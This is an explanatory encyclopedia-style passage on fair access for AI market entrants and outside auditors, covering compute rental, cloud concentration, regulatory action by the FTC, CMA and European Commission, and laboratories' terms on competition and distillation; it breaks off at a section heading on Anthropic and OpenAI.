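# Fair Access for New Entrants and Auditors to Compute, Model APIs and Evaluations

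## What is fair access, and whose consent does it depend on?

In artificial intelligence, fair access is the idea that companies which control something others need should decide who gets it by open and even-handed rules. This covers the specialised chips that run AI models, the models themselves, and the means of testing them. The phrase has no settled legal definition, and people use it about two kinds of applicant. A new entrant is a company trying to start competing in models, in products that run on another company's model, or in auditing. An outside evaluator is a person or body that does not work for a laboratory but tests its models or checks its safety practices. An evaluator that checks claims against a standard is an auditor. A laboratory is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are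 the best known.

### From the chip to the user

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. To train a model, its developer runs huge quantities of data through it and adjusts the weights until its answers improve. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them in data centres, and so does running the model afterwards for millions of users.

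Several businesses lie between the chip and the user. The industry at the end of 2026 is some way from the competitive supply chain that Stucke and Ezrachi describe in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, which would have several rivals at every layer and no company active in more than one.

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, also tracks the other large designers, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These figures are estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and most of Epoch's uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. Google long kept its TPU chips for its own data centres and cloud customers, but it now sells them to outsiders too. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of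 AI chips* (2026) lists Apple, Meta and Oracle among the clients.

Few newcomers can afford to buy thousands of chips, so they rent computing power from other companies. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. All of them except Meta run major cloud businesses. AI services make up about a third of the wider cloud market, in which Amazon had 26% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Smaller suppliers are gaining. SpaceX, which now includes the laboratory xAI, has 3%, while the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2% each, according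 to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which uses the same data.

The laboratories that train the models rent compute themselves. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Some of these suppliers also own shares in the laboratories and compete with them. Stucke and Ezrachi note that by 2024 Google had invested more than $2 billion in Anthropic and Amazon more than $4 billion, and Google also trains competing models.

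Training a model produces a set of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights, which lets newcomers use these open-weight models without a laboratory's consent, though they still depend on the owners of the chips. Many others keep the weights of their best models as a trade secret and sell only access to the models.

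Laboratories sell access to their models mostly through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers. A start-up can build a legal research tool this way without training a model. The tool sends customers' questions to the laboratory's model and displays the answers. The start-up never sees the model's code, training data or weights, while the laboratory receives everything the start-up sends. A developer that collects enough answers can also train its own model to imitate the original, which engineers call distillation. This is one reason laboratories watch who is buying.

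The last link in the chain is the finished product, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool, and its distribution. Companies that already have an audience have the advantage here. Google's Gemini app reached one billion users in 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), and the large platforms build their own models into search engines, computer operating systems and social media. An entrant with an excellent assistant may still need a place on a phone or in a messaging service that a competitor runs. Google is the only company with a strong position at every link. An incumbent is a company that already holds compute, models, distribution or testing channels that others need.

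### Where testing fits in

Testers can access a model at different points along this chain. Black-box access means putting questions to the API or the finished product and studying the answers, which anyone with an account can do. Grey-box access adds further signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) or its weights. For a closed model, this generally means working under the laboratory's control. How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are testing.

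OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models that perform well above anything on sale, according to an Axios report that HuffPost Greece's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarised in November 2026. Nobody outside the companies can test these models without an invitation. Some checks have little to do with querying a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists training processes, governance records and interviews with staff among the things an auditor may need.

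Entrants have a different interest in testing. Customers compare models by their scores on public benchmarks and leaderboards, so newcomers need a fair chance to appear there. This makes the organisers of those rankings gatekeepers too.

### Two claims on the same companies

The entrant's claim rests on competition. If a few companies control the inputs and also sell the finished product, they can withhold those inputs from a rival that might have offered something better or cheaper. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that preferential partnerships in chips and cloud services could give a few companies a lasting advantage. In earlier work on AI infrastructure, the OECD singled out exclusive agreements, which can cut rivals off from compute or customers. The claim is weaker when the entrant can buy an equivalent service elsewhere, because it then loses little if one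 supplier refuses it. Competition law reflects this and generally imposes a duty to supply only if the supplier is powerful and no realistic substitute exists, among other conditions.

Auditors want access so that they can check what a laboratory says about itself. Companies publish their own safety results, but Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell under what conditions the company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. They argue that trust needs independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information. Several of the group work for organisations that assess laboratories, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the argument. They do have some evidence, since government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed.

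An auditor has a harder time than an entrant finding a substitute for a developer's model. If Anthropic turns an auditor away, the auditor can't check Anthropic's claims by testing a Google model. But the auditor needs less access than the entrant, because it doesn't need the right to resell the model or enough capacity to serve a million customers.

The same laboratories decide whether competitors and evaluators get access. A laboratory can close either group's API accounts, often under the same terms of service. Brundage and colleagues report that laboratories usually give evaluators access to non-public systems through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that laboratories have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

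Governments can sometimes veto access too. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had agreed to open its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the US administration approved. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI called its own restriction temporary and said it should not become the long-term default.

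### Good reasons to say no

An incumbent that refuses access may be short of capacity rather than protecting its position. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that customers use up new capacity almost as fast as the company adds it, IT Masters Mag reports, and Nvidia cannot meet the demand for its processors either. Some customers therefore have to wait, and choosing which ones is harder because a supplier that rations chips also influences which developers succeed.

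Misuse is another reason to limit access, and few people would want a model like GPT-6 Cyber on open sale. The model finds and exploits software flaws, and OpenAI released it in November 2026 to a small group of vetted security customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated it "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework.

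Wider access also creates risks to security and trade secrets. Each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to get them, and a competitor could learn a lot from training records. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but they observe that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission) under strict conditions. Secrecy is therefore a better argument for putting conditions on access than for refusing it.

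But a company that simply does not want a rival or a critic can give any of these reasons too. If it says it has no capacity, the applicant usually cannot find out whether that is true or just a polite excuse.

### How companies refuse

A refusal can take several forms, and only some of them leave a decision that anyone could challenge. The examples are invented.

- Outright refusal is a plain no. A cloud company writes to a model developer that it will not rent it any chips.
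- Withdrawal ends access that the applicant already had. A laboratory closes the API account of a coding start-up a week after the start-up launches a rival product.
- Constructive refusal is an offer on terms, such as price, delay or technical limits, that make the access useless. A laboratory lets an evaluator test a model for one afternoon, when the test takes three weeks.
- Silence is the absence of any decision. An auditor applies in March, sends two reminders, and by September has had no reply.

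In competition law, "refusal to supply" means a powerful company's decision not to deal with a customer or rival. The term is harder to apply when the company doesn't answer a request, because it can say that it never refused.

### Discretion, contract and legal right

An applicant's options after a refusal depend on the basis of its access. Where access is discretionary, the company may grant or refuse it as it pleases. Vetted programmes such as the one for GPT-6 Cyber come close to this, even when the vetting is careful. Discretion also favours people with connections, or at least invites the suspicion that it does. *Getting Access*, a November 2026 blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, relays hearsay that a small group of American physicists is arranging preferred access to models and compute from the leading laboratories. Without published rules, outsiders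 have no easy way to confirm or dismiss it.

A contract gives a customer firmer protection, because the customer can insist on what it promises, though no more than that, and sue if the supplier breaks it. But the supplier usually drafts the terms, which may let it suspend the account, change the price or end the service at short notice.

A legal right to access exists whether or not the company agrees. It may come from competition law, which in some circumstances obliges a powerful company to deal with others, or from legislation that lets a regulator or its appointed experts inspect. The right still has to be enforced, and a start-up with six months' money left may run out before the proceedings end. Contract, discretion and legal right can overlap. For example, a customer with an API contract may ask for a higher usage limit, which the laboratory is free to refuse, and then complain to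 a competition authority if it does.

### Five tests

Whatever the basis, one can judge how a company handles a request without knowing its motives. The five tests below are a working guide, not a legal standard.

- Published criteria: applicants can read in advance what they must show.
- Equal treatment of like applicants: two applicants in the same position get the same answer, whether or not one of them competes with the company or has criticised it.
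- Reasons given: a refusal comes with an explanation specific enough to answer.
- Terms that allow real use: the access is sufficient for the purpose for which the applicant sought it.
- A way to appeal: someone other than the person who made the decision can look at it again.

None of these five tests obliges a company to grant access, so a laboratory can refuse a request for a dangerous model and still pass them all. Detailed criteria can help a malicious applicant pose as a legitimate one, so some of the vetting has to stay private. The equality test depends on who counts as "like", and a laboratory will say that a rival developer differs from an ordinary customer because the rival has more to gain from distillation. That argument is fair if the laboratory has evidence of distillation, but weak if it can show only that the two compete.

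Suppose that a start-up called Quillon sells software that answers tenants' letters for housing associations. The software runs on a laboratory's API, and Quillon's usage limit is enough for three clients. It has forty clients waiting, so it asks for a higher limit. Quillon meets the spending and security requirements published on the laboratory's website. Two firms of the same size get their increase within a week. Quillon, whose product competes with the laboratory's own office assistant, waits four months and receives an email that mentions "capacity". When it appeals, it receives the same email. The laboratory has published its criteria, but it fails the other tests of fair access. It has treated like applicants differently, given a reason too vague to answer, left Quillon with too little access to build a business on, and offered no real review. This is a constructive refusal, even though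 the laboratory never explicitly rejected the request.

Now suppose an insurer asks an auditor, Tarn Assurance, to check the same laboratory's claim that an unreleased model turns down 99% of requests for help with writing malicious software. Tarn asks for the weights. The laboratory refuses within ten days, explains the risk of theft, and instead offers three weeks on its premises with unlimited queries to the model. Tarn may publish its findings after the laboratory has checked them for factual errors. The laboratory has no published criteria for choosing evaluators, so Tarn cannot tell whether another auditor would have got more access, and it has nobody to appeal to. The laboratory's response still does well on two of the tests, because its reasons are specific and its terms allow real use. Counting refusals requires many queries but not the weights. The terms would not suffice if the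 claim were that the model has no hidden behaviour that ordinary queries fail to trigger.

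## How do newcomers get compute, and on what terms?

Newcomers usually rent compute, and the terms depend on how much they need and for how long. Most AI chips, or accelerators, are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Training a model takes many accelerators working together for weeks, so a cloud provider with plenty of single machines to rent may have no block large enough. Running a finished model for customers may take fewer chips at a time, but it takes them every day for as long as the product is on sale.

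A newcomer can rent compute on demand, reserve capacity, use cloud credits, take investment that commits it to spending on the investor's cloud, buy capacity from a rival laboratory, or apply to a public programme. Many combine several of these.

### Renting by the hour or by the year

On-demand rental is the simplest arrangement. The customer opens an account, picks a type of machine and pays by the hour, with no commitment to keep renting. The provider usually limits how many accelerators each account may use, and a customer who wants more has to ask. On-demand rates are generally the highest, and the provider does not promise that a machine will be available, so in a shortage the customer has to wait or go elsewhere.

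Accelerators were in severely short supply in late 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, found evidence of waits of several months on the major clouds in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). One developer told reporters that AI servers were impossible to get without an existing contract or payment in advance. A cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve the growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but "can't commit to long term deals". According to another internal document, the cause was a few large customers that had steep discounts and used a disproportionate share of the scarce chips. FTC staff could not tell whether the first company's service to start-ups had improved since. Supply was still tight in October 2026.

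A customer that reserves capacity agrees to pay for a number of accelerators for a fixed period, whether or not it uses them, and often pays part of the price up front. In return, the provider sets the accelerators aside, so the customer keeps them even in a shortage. The provider's sales staff decide who gets a large block and at what price. When the contract ends, the customer may face a higher price or find that someone else has taken the accelerators.

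Some contracts that look like reservations only provide discounts. Under a committed spend agreement, the customer promises to spend a set amount over a period and pays lower rates in return. The agreement doesn't necessarily guarantee that a particular machine will be available on a particular day. A newcomer that needs chips for a training run should therefore check that the contract guarantees capacity as well as price.

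### An example: 256 accelerators for six weeks

Suppose a newcomer needs 256 accelerators for six weeks (1,008 hours), or 258,048 accelerator-hours. The hourly rates below are round figures for illustration, not taken from any provider's price list. Actual prices vary by chip, region and provider, and large customers negotiate their own.

| Arrangement | Rate per accelerator-hour | Hours the newcomer pays for | Bill |
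|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $4 | 258,048 | $1.03 million |
| Reserved for six weeks | $3 | 258,048 | $0.77 million |
| Reserved for a year | $2 | 2,242,560 | $4.49 million |

The six-week reservation saves about $258,000 if the training run goes to plan. If faults or delays leave the chips idle more than a quarter of the time, renting on demand would have cost the newcomer less, as long as it could get the machines.

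The year-long contract has the lowest hourly rate but by far the highest total bill. It is cheaper than on-demand rental only if the newcomer uses the chips for more than 26 weeks. A company that used them for six weeks and then left them idle would effectively pay more than $17 for each hour of use. An established laboratory has enough work to fill the year, so it gets the $2 rate, while a newcomer with a single training run pays twice as much for the same chip. Both customers can see the same price list, so the provider has not discriminated against either of them.

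### Cloud credits

Cloud credits are vouchers that a provider gives to start-ups to spend on its services, often through a start-up programme or on an investor's recommendation. The provider decides who qualifies, when the credits expire and what they can buy. It doesn't usually take shares in return, but it gains a customer whose engineers learn its tools and store their data on its machines. Credits don't reserve chips, so they are of limited help in a shortage. At the on-demand rate above, $100,000 of credit would pay for the 256 accelerators for about four days.

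Smaller cloud companies complain that they cannot match these offers. In its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that credits were not harming competition at present, but could if their value grew or their scope changed. It reached a similar view on committed spend agreements. These are widespread and influence where customers place their work, but the CMA found that rival providers can profitably compete against them.

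### Investment that comes with a cloud bill

A few newcomers have obtained compute on a much larger scale by selling a stake to a cloud company and agreeing to spend much of the money on its services. The FTC's study covered the three largest partnerships of this kind. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies involved to hand over contracts and internal documents. Its staff used what they received up to September 2024 along with public reports, which are the source of the sums in the table.

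| Partnership | Investment by the cloud company | Laboratory's commitment to spend on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment linked to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a partner and much of the money returns to it as revenue. One cloud company noted internally that its risk was limited because it could resell or use any infrastructure it built for its partner. At least one company has said publicly that it negotiates investments and cloud contracts separately. The documents suggest otherwise, since one company listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the deal.

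The laboratories received discounted compute and access to the cloud companies' business customers. In return, they gave the cloud companies shares or rights to future profits, and in some cases some control over their business. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the laboratory. Microsoft held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one contract effectively stopped the laboratory from releasing a new model through its own API before the model appeared on the partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers.

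Cloud companies also learned a good deal about their partners, including their finances, infrastructure needs and model development methods. All three cloud companies build their own models. One company's internal papers described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. Another company wrote that partnering would teach it the "art" of refining such models sooner than if it waited for its own to mature.

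The effect on other newcomers is less clear. Staff suggested that a cloud company with a stake in one laboratory might have a reason to limit the compute it offers to others. They also said that exclusive deals could keep smaller cloud companies from winning the largest customers, and so from growing into useful alternatives. They did not show that either had happened. The study was not a formal legal or economic analysis and made no finding of illegal conduct. Staff said they would need evidence from companies outside the five to judge the effect on competition.

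In a joint statement, Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak partly concurred with the study and partly dissented (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). Ferguson became chairman within days, when the administration changed, and by August 2025 Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, considered the study's significance uncertain. Some of the terms have also changed. For example, Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

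### Renting from a rival laboratory

Anyone who rents compute from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is renting from a company that also develops competing models. This overlap is even clearer when the provider is itself an AI lab, as Anthropic is, or owns one, as SpaceX does.

A laboratory that rents out compute decides whom to supply, and it needs the same chips for its own training runs and its customers. A sensible contract would fix the number of accelerators and the dates, and specify what the laboratory owes if it takes them back. Without those terms, a newcomer has little protection in a shortage, because the laboratory can put its own work first. Competition law might then oblige the laboratory to supply the newcomer, but only under strict conditions.

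A provider that rents compute to a newcomer can see when the newcomer starts a large run, how many chips it uses and how quickly its demand is growing, even if the provider never looks at the newcomer's data or weights. FTC staff found a related problem on cloud platforms that offer many developers' models, where at least one cloud company could compare use of its own models with use of other developers' models, and used the comparison in business decisions. A newcomer can ask for a contract that keeps such information from the provider's model-building staff, but it may struggle to check that the provider complies.

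### Public programmes

Governments also offer compute, mostly for research. Public bodies and expert reviewers choose among applicants using published criteria. Successful applicants usually pay nothing, but they accept limits on what they can use the compute for and for how long, and they generally have to report what they did. A company normally can't use this free compute to run a product for paying customers.

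The EU's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, with staff who help companies use them. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and participating countries, had selected 19 by October 2025. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. Start-ups and small companies from the EU and associated countries can apply online for free time for research and innovation. Under the access rules of 2025, they chose a lane by size:

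- Playground, for companies trying out a supercomputer for the first time
- Fast Lane, for requests of up to 50,000 GPU-hours
- Large Scale, for anything bigger.

EuroHPC aimed to answer small requests within days and assessed large ones on fixed dates. The six-week job in the example would need the Large Scale lane.

The UK's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia accelerators, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, runs the applications. Its Gateway route has offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months through a short application. That would run 256 accelerators for about 39 hours, which is enough to test an idea or adapt an existing model. Larger allocations come through competitive calls.

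In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Other federal agencies take part, and companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contribute compute or credits. Applicants submit a short proposal, and reviewers match successful projects to a machine or a cloud account. The pilot is open to researchers and teachers at American universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. Small companies can apply if they hold certain federal grants, which rules out many start-ups. In the pilot, a "start-up" project is a small trial allocation for researchers, not a project for new companies.

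Even after a quick decision, a successful applicant may have to wait for a slot on a busy machine. Public programmes suit academic groups, early experiments and some outside evaluators, who often need far less compute than a developer does. A newcomer that wants to train and sell a large model will normally need a commercial supplier too.

### Why it is hard to leave

A newcomer that accepts a provider's credits or discounts may find it hard to switch if a better offer appears a year later. The CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. Some of them may be satisfied, but the CMA also found that fees and technical obstacles hold customers back.

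Transfer fees, or egress fees, are charges for moving data out of a provider's cloud. At an illustrative rate of five cents a gigabyte, moving 300 terabytes costs $15,000. That is about 1.5% of the on-demand bill for the training run above, so it would hardly affect the decision. But for a small company that stores the same amount of data and spends $10,000 a month, it is six weeks' budget. The CMA likewise found that the fees weigh most on smaller customers and on those with a lot of stored data.

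Many businesses depend on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, so Microsoft's cloud competitors need to offer them too. The CMA found that Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charges some of its own cloud customers. Customers usually cannot use their existing licences on Amazon's or Google's cloud. These terms matter little for training a model, which rarely depends on Microsoft software. They are more likely to affect a newcomer that sells AI tools to businesses whose records are already on Microsoft's cloud.

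Chip-specific code is often the hardest dependency to escape. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia hardware, and Amazon's chips through Neuron, which works only with Amazon's. General-purpose programming tools hide some of the differences, but a team that has tuned its software for one chip must still rewrite and test the parts that interact directly with the hardware before switching to another.

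When the FTC wrote its report, Amazon's and Google's own chips were available only through their clouds, so a customer who left either cloud also lost access to its chips. Google has since sold chips to outsiders, which has made its customers less dependent on its cloud. Changing clouds is slow even for a well-funded laboratory. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

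### The UK: a finding, then promises

The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in UK cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had between 30% and 40% of basic infrastructure services, such as processing and storage, while Google, in third place, had between 5% and 10%. Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. As an illustration, rather than a measure of actual overcharging, the CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would cost them about £500 million a year.

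The CMA blamed concentration, barriers to entry, obstacles to switching, and Microsoft's licensing. Instead of imposing remedies, the panel that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status". This legal label allows the CMA to set conduct rules for a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity.

The board was more lenient on cloud services. On 31 March 2026 it accepted non-binding commitments from Microsoft and Amazon on transfer fees and on making their services work with other clouds, and it announced a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software but not of Amazon, Tech Policy Press reported. Smaller cloud companies had complained that the largest providers have unfair access to ministers and senior officials when public contracts are at stake.

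The commitments have had some effect. By October both companies had removed transfer fees for customers who switch provider and had begun connecting their data centres with rivals, starting with Google, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. AWS gives departing customers credits to cover the transfer. The Stack reported that it charges cost price for other data that a customer sends to a new provider, but not for data sent to the customer's own users or to third parties. The CMA wants both companies to do more, and in November 2026 it began asking cloud developers for evidence about the tools they use to manage logins and to run software across many machines (CMA, 2026).

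The CMA is now dealing with licensing through its Microsoft investigation. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for a group of products that includes Windows Server and SQL Server, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). If it confirms the status, the CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose which cloud to use their licences on, and whether other AI suppliers can compete on equal terms with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Its final decision is due by February 2027.

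Microsoft disputes the findings and welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud does not justify the status. But the CMA has kept open the option of a formal cloud investigation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, complained in ITPro's *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA still has no timetable for acting on licences. The group has an interest in the outcome, but by then more than a year had passed since the CMA found the harm.

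### The EU: gatekeeper status and the right to switch

In November 2025, the European Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. It opened a third into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. Neither cloud meets the DMA's usual size thresholds, so the Commission would have to rely on other evidence to designate them.

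On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, they should be gatekeepers. Its reasons, given in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), include large and settled customer bases, high switching costs and spending on capacity that seems to have outpaced competitors'. It also said their AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. AWS has about 30% of the European market and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

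The Commission had not announced a final decision by the end of November 2026. Two people with direct knowledge of the matter expected it to designate both clouds as gatekeepers within weeks and add conditions to those already in the DMA, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The companies would then have six months to comply, so the duties would probably apply from mid-2027. Existing DMA duties limit how far a gatekeeper can favour its own products and require it to let customers move their data and connect other services. They don't require it to find chips for a newcomer during a shortage.

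Both companies object. AWS says that customers in Europe have plenty of choice and that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services (ITPro, *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks 'deterring European investment and innovation'*). Microsoft says regulators are ignoring Google's growing power in the cloud.

AWS is right that the Data Act covers some of the same issues. The Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives cloud customers the right to switch provider or move their data to their own machines. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. If that is not technically feasible, it must explain why and may take up to seven months. After the move, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

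Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, but no more than it costs them. From that date they may not charge for switching at all, and the ban covers transfer fees. They may still charge transfer fees at cost to a customer that uses two clouds side by side. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the rules.

The Act's definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties. A newcomer that left the year-long contract in the example after six weeks could take its data without paying a transfer fee, but it might still owe a penalty for the remaining 46 weeks. The Act also doesn't require the next provider to accept the customer or have chips available, so it helps most when compute is plentiful and customers have other providers to choose from.

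### Are the barriers falling?

Some people think newcomers' difficulties with compute are shrinking, in large part because of open-weight models. A company that wants a model to read insurance claims can download one and fine-tune it on its own examples, which may take a few dozen accelerators for a few days. The original developer has already paid for the more expensive initial training.

Training has also become more efficient. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million, assuming $2 an hour. That was far less than many people expected for a model of its quality. But DeepSeek acknowledged that the figure left out earlier research and failed experiments, and a newcomer would have to pay for its own research and experiments.

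Smaller models can now do work that once needed very large ones. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on a widely used test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, also passed 60%. But that score only matches what larger models achieved two years earlier, and a company that wants to match the best current models still needs a lot of compute.

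New cloud firms such as CoreWeave give newcomers more suppliers to choose from, but not all of their capacity reaches newcomers. Microsoft, an incumbent, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's stock market filing. The CMA remains doubtful about entry into cloud infrastructure, because a new provider has to spend heavily on data centres and equipment that are hard to resell, and larger rivals have lower average costs.

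The two sides often have different newcomers in mind. Someone building a product on an open-weight model can probably find enough compute on demand. A company that wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of accelerators together for months. The labs the FTC studied secured compute on that scale by accepting investment from cloud companies on those companies' terms.

Regulators also differ on how much AI has changed the cloud market. The CMA concluded in 2025 that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of provider, although it expected that role to grow. Less than a year later, the Commission called AI tools and partnerships decisive. Both could be right, since they looked at different territories and applied different laws. But if the Commission is right, a newcomer would find it harder to win customers from a large cloud company.

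## When can a laboratory refuse or withdraw access to its models?

A newcomer that builds its product on a laboratory's model depends on that laboratory for as long as the product is on sale. Competition law aside, the laboratory can generally refuse a new customer for any reason and drop an existing one whenever the contract allows.

### What the customer signs

Most customers accept a laboratory's standard terms when they open an account. A large customer may negotiate different notice periods, prices and safeguards. The standard terms matter most to newcomers, who rarely have the bargaining power to change them.

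Anthropic has the broadest rule on competition. Its *Commercial Terms* prohibit customers from using the service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces the full clause, which also bars reverse engineering, resale without Anthropic's approval, and helping anyone else do these things.

OpenAI's rule is narrower. Its *Business Terms* forbid customers to use the model's output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". They separately ban model extraction, which is querying a model to reconstruct it. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement also includes a "Permitted Exception", broadly for models that sort or label data for the customer's own use. Google's terms for its Gemini API similarly forbid customers to develop models that compete with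 the service.

The difference would matter to Quillon, the invented start-up whose software answers tenants' letters and competes with a laboratory's office assistant. OpenAI's clause would not stop Quillon from selling that software as long as it didn't train a rival model on the answers, but Anthropic's clause, read literally, would prohibit the product. Anthropic does not apply the clause that way to everyone, since it sells its Claude models to the makers of several coding tools that compete with its own Claude Code. But a customer relying on this tolerance has less security than one whose contract clearly permits its product, because Anthropic could start enforcing the clause at any time.

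Laboratories also reserve the right to cut customers off. According to ConductAtlas' *Service Termination and Suspension Rights*, Anthropic can suspend access immediately if, for example, it believes the customer has broken the terms or it faces a legal problem. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas interprets OpenAI's general terms of use as allowing the company to restrict an account without notice, although business customers sign separate agreements that may give them more protection. Google can suspend users who break its policies on generative AI, and can close their whole Google account if the violations are severe or repeated. A small company that keeps its email and documents with Google could lose those too.

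Suspension is the harsher power in practice, because the laboratory can act on its own belief that the customer has breached the terms, and the customer has to argue afterwards. The same clauses let a laboratory close the account of a researcher probing its models for weaknesses. Even 30 days is short for a business with paying clients. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so within a month Quillon would have to rewrite its prompts, test a new model on thousands of old letters and explain the change to its clients.

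### Why laboratories worry about distillation

The bans on competing models mainly target distillation. With only black-box access, a developer can send a strong model many prompts, train its own model on the answers, and repeat the process wherever the copy is weak. The copy gains some of the skill that the original laboratory spent heavily to create, and it can cost a small fraction as much to build.

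Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique that laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They object to rivals distilling those models without permission. They also argue that a distilled copy may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

A single request made for distillation looks like any other request. The signs of distillation appear across many requests, and include huge volumes, systematic coverage of one skill after another, and many accounts that behave alike. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check these figures, which come from Anthropic's analysis of its own records, but they show that a laboratory can give specific grounds for suspecting distillation.

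### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf was a coding tool that let developers use models from several laboratories, and Claude was among the most popular. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. At the start of June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given the company less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 series, and that Windsurf had wanted to keep paying for the full capacity.

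Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two explanations. He told a TechCrunch event that it would be "odd" for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to keep what it had for customers who would stay with it.

Windsurf had few options. It bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, but they did not have enough. It also let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on a Google model. Developers could therefore still use Claude in Windsurf, but Anthropic had made it more expensive and less convenient.

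The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf. Windsurf then regained direct access to Claude. A general shortage of compute is unlikely to have ended in the same weeks, so the prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf probably mattered more than capacity.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025

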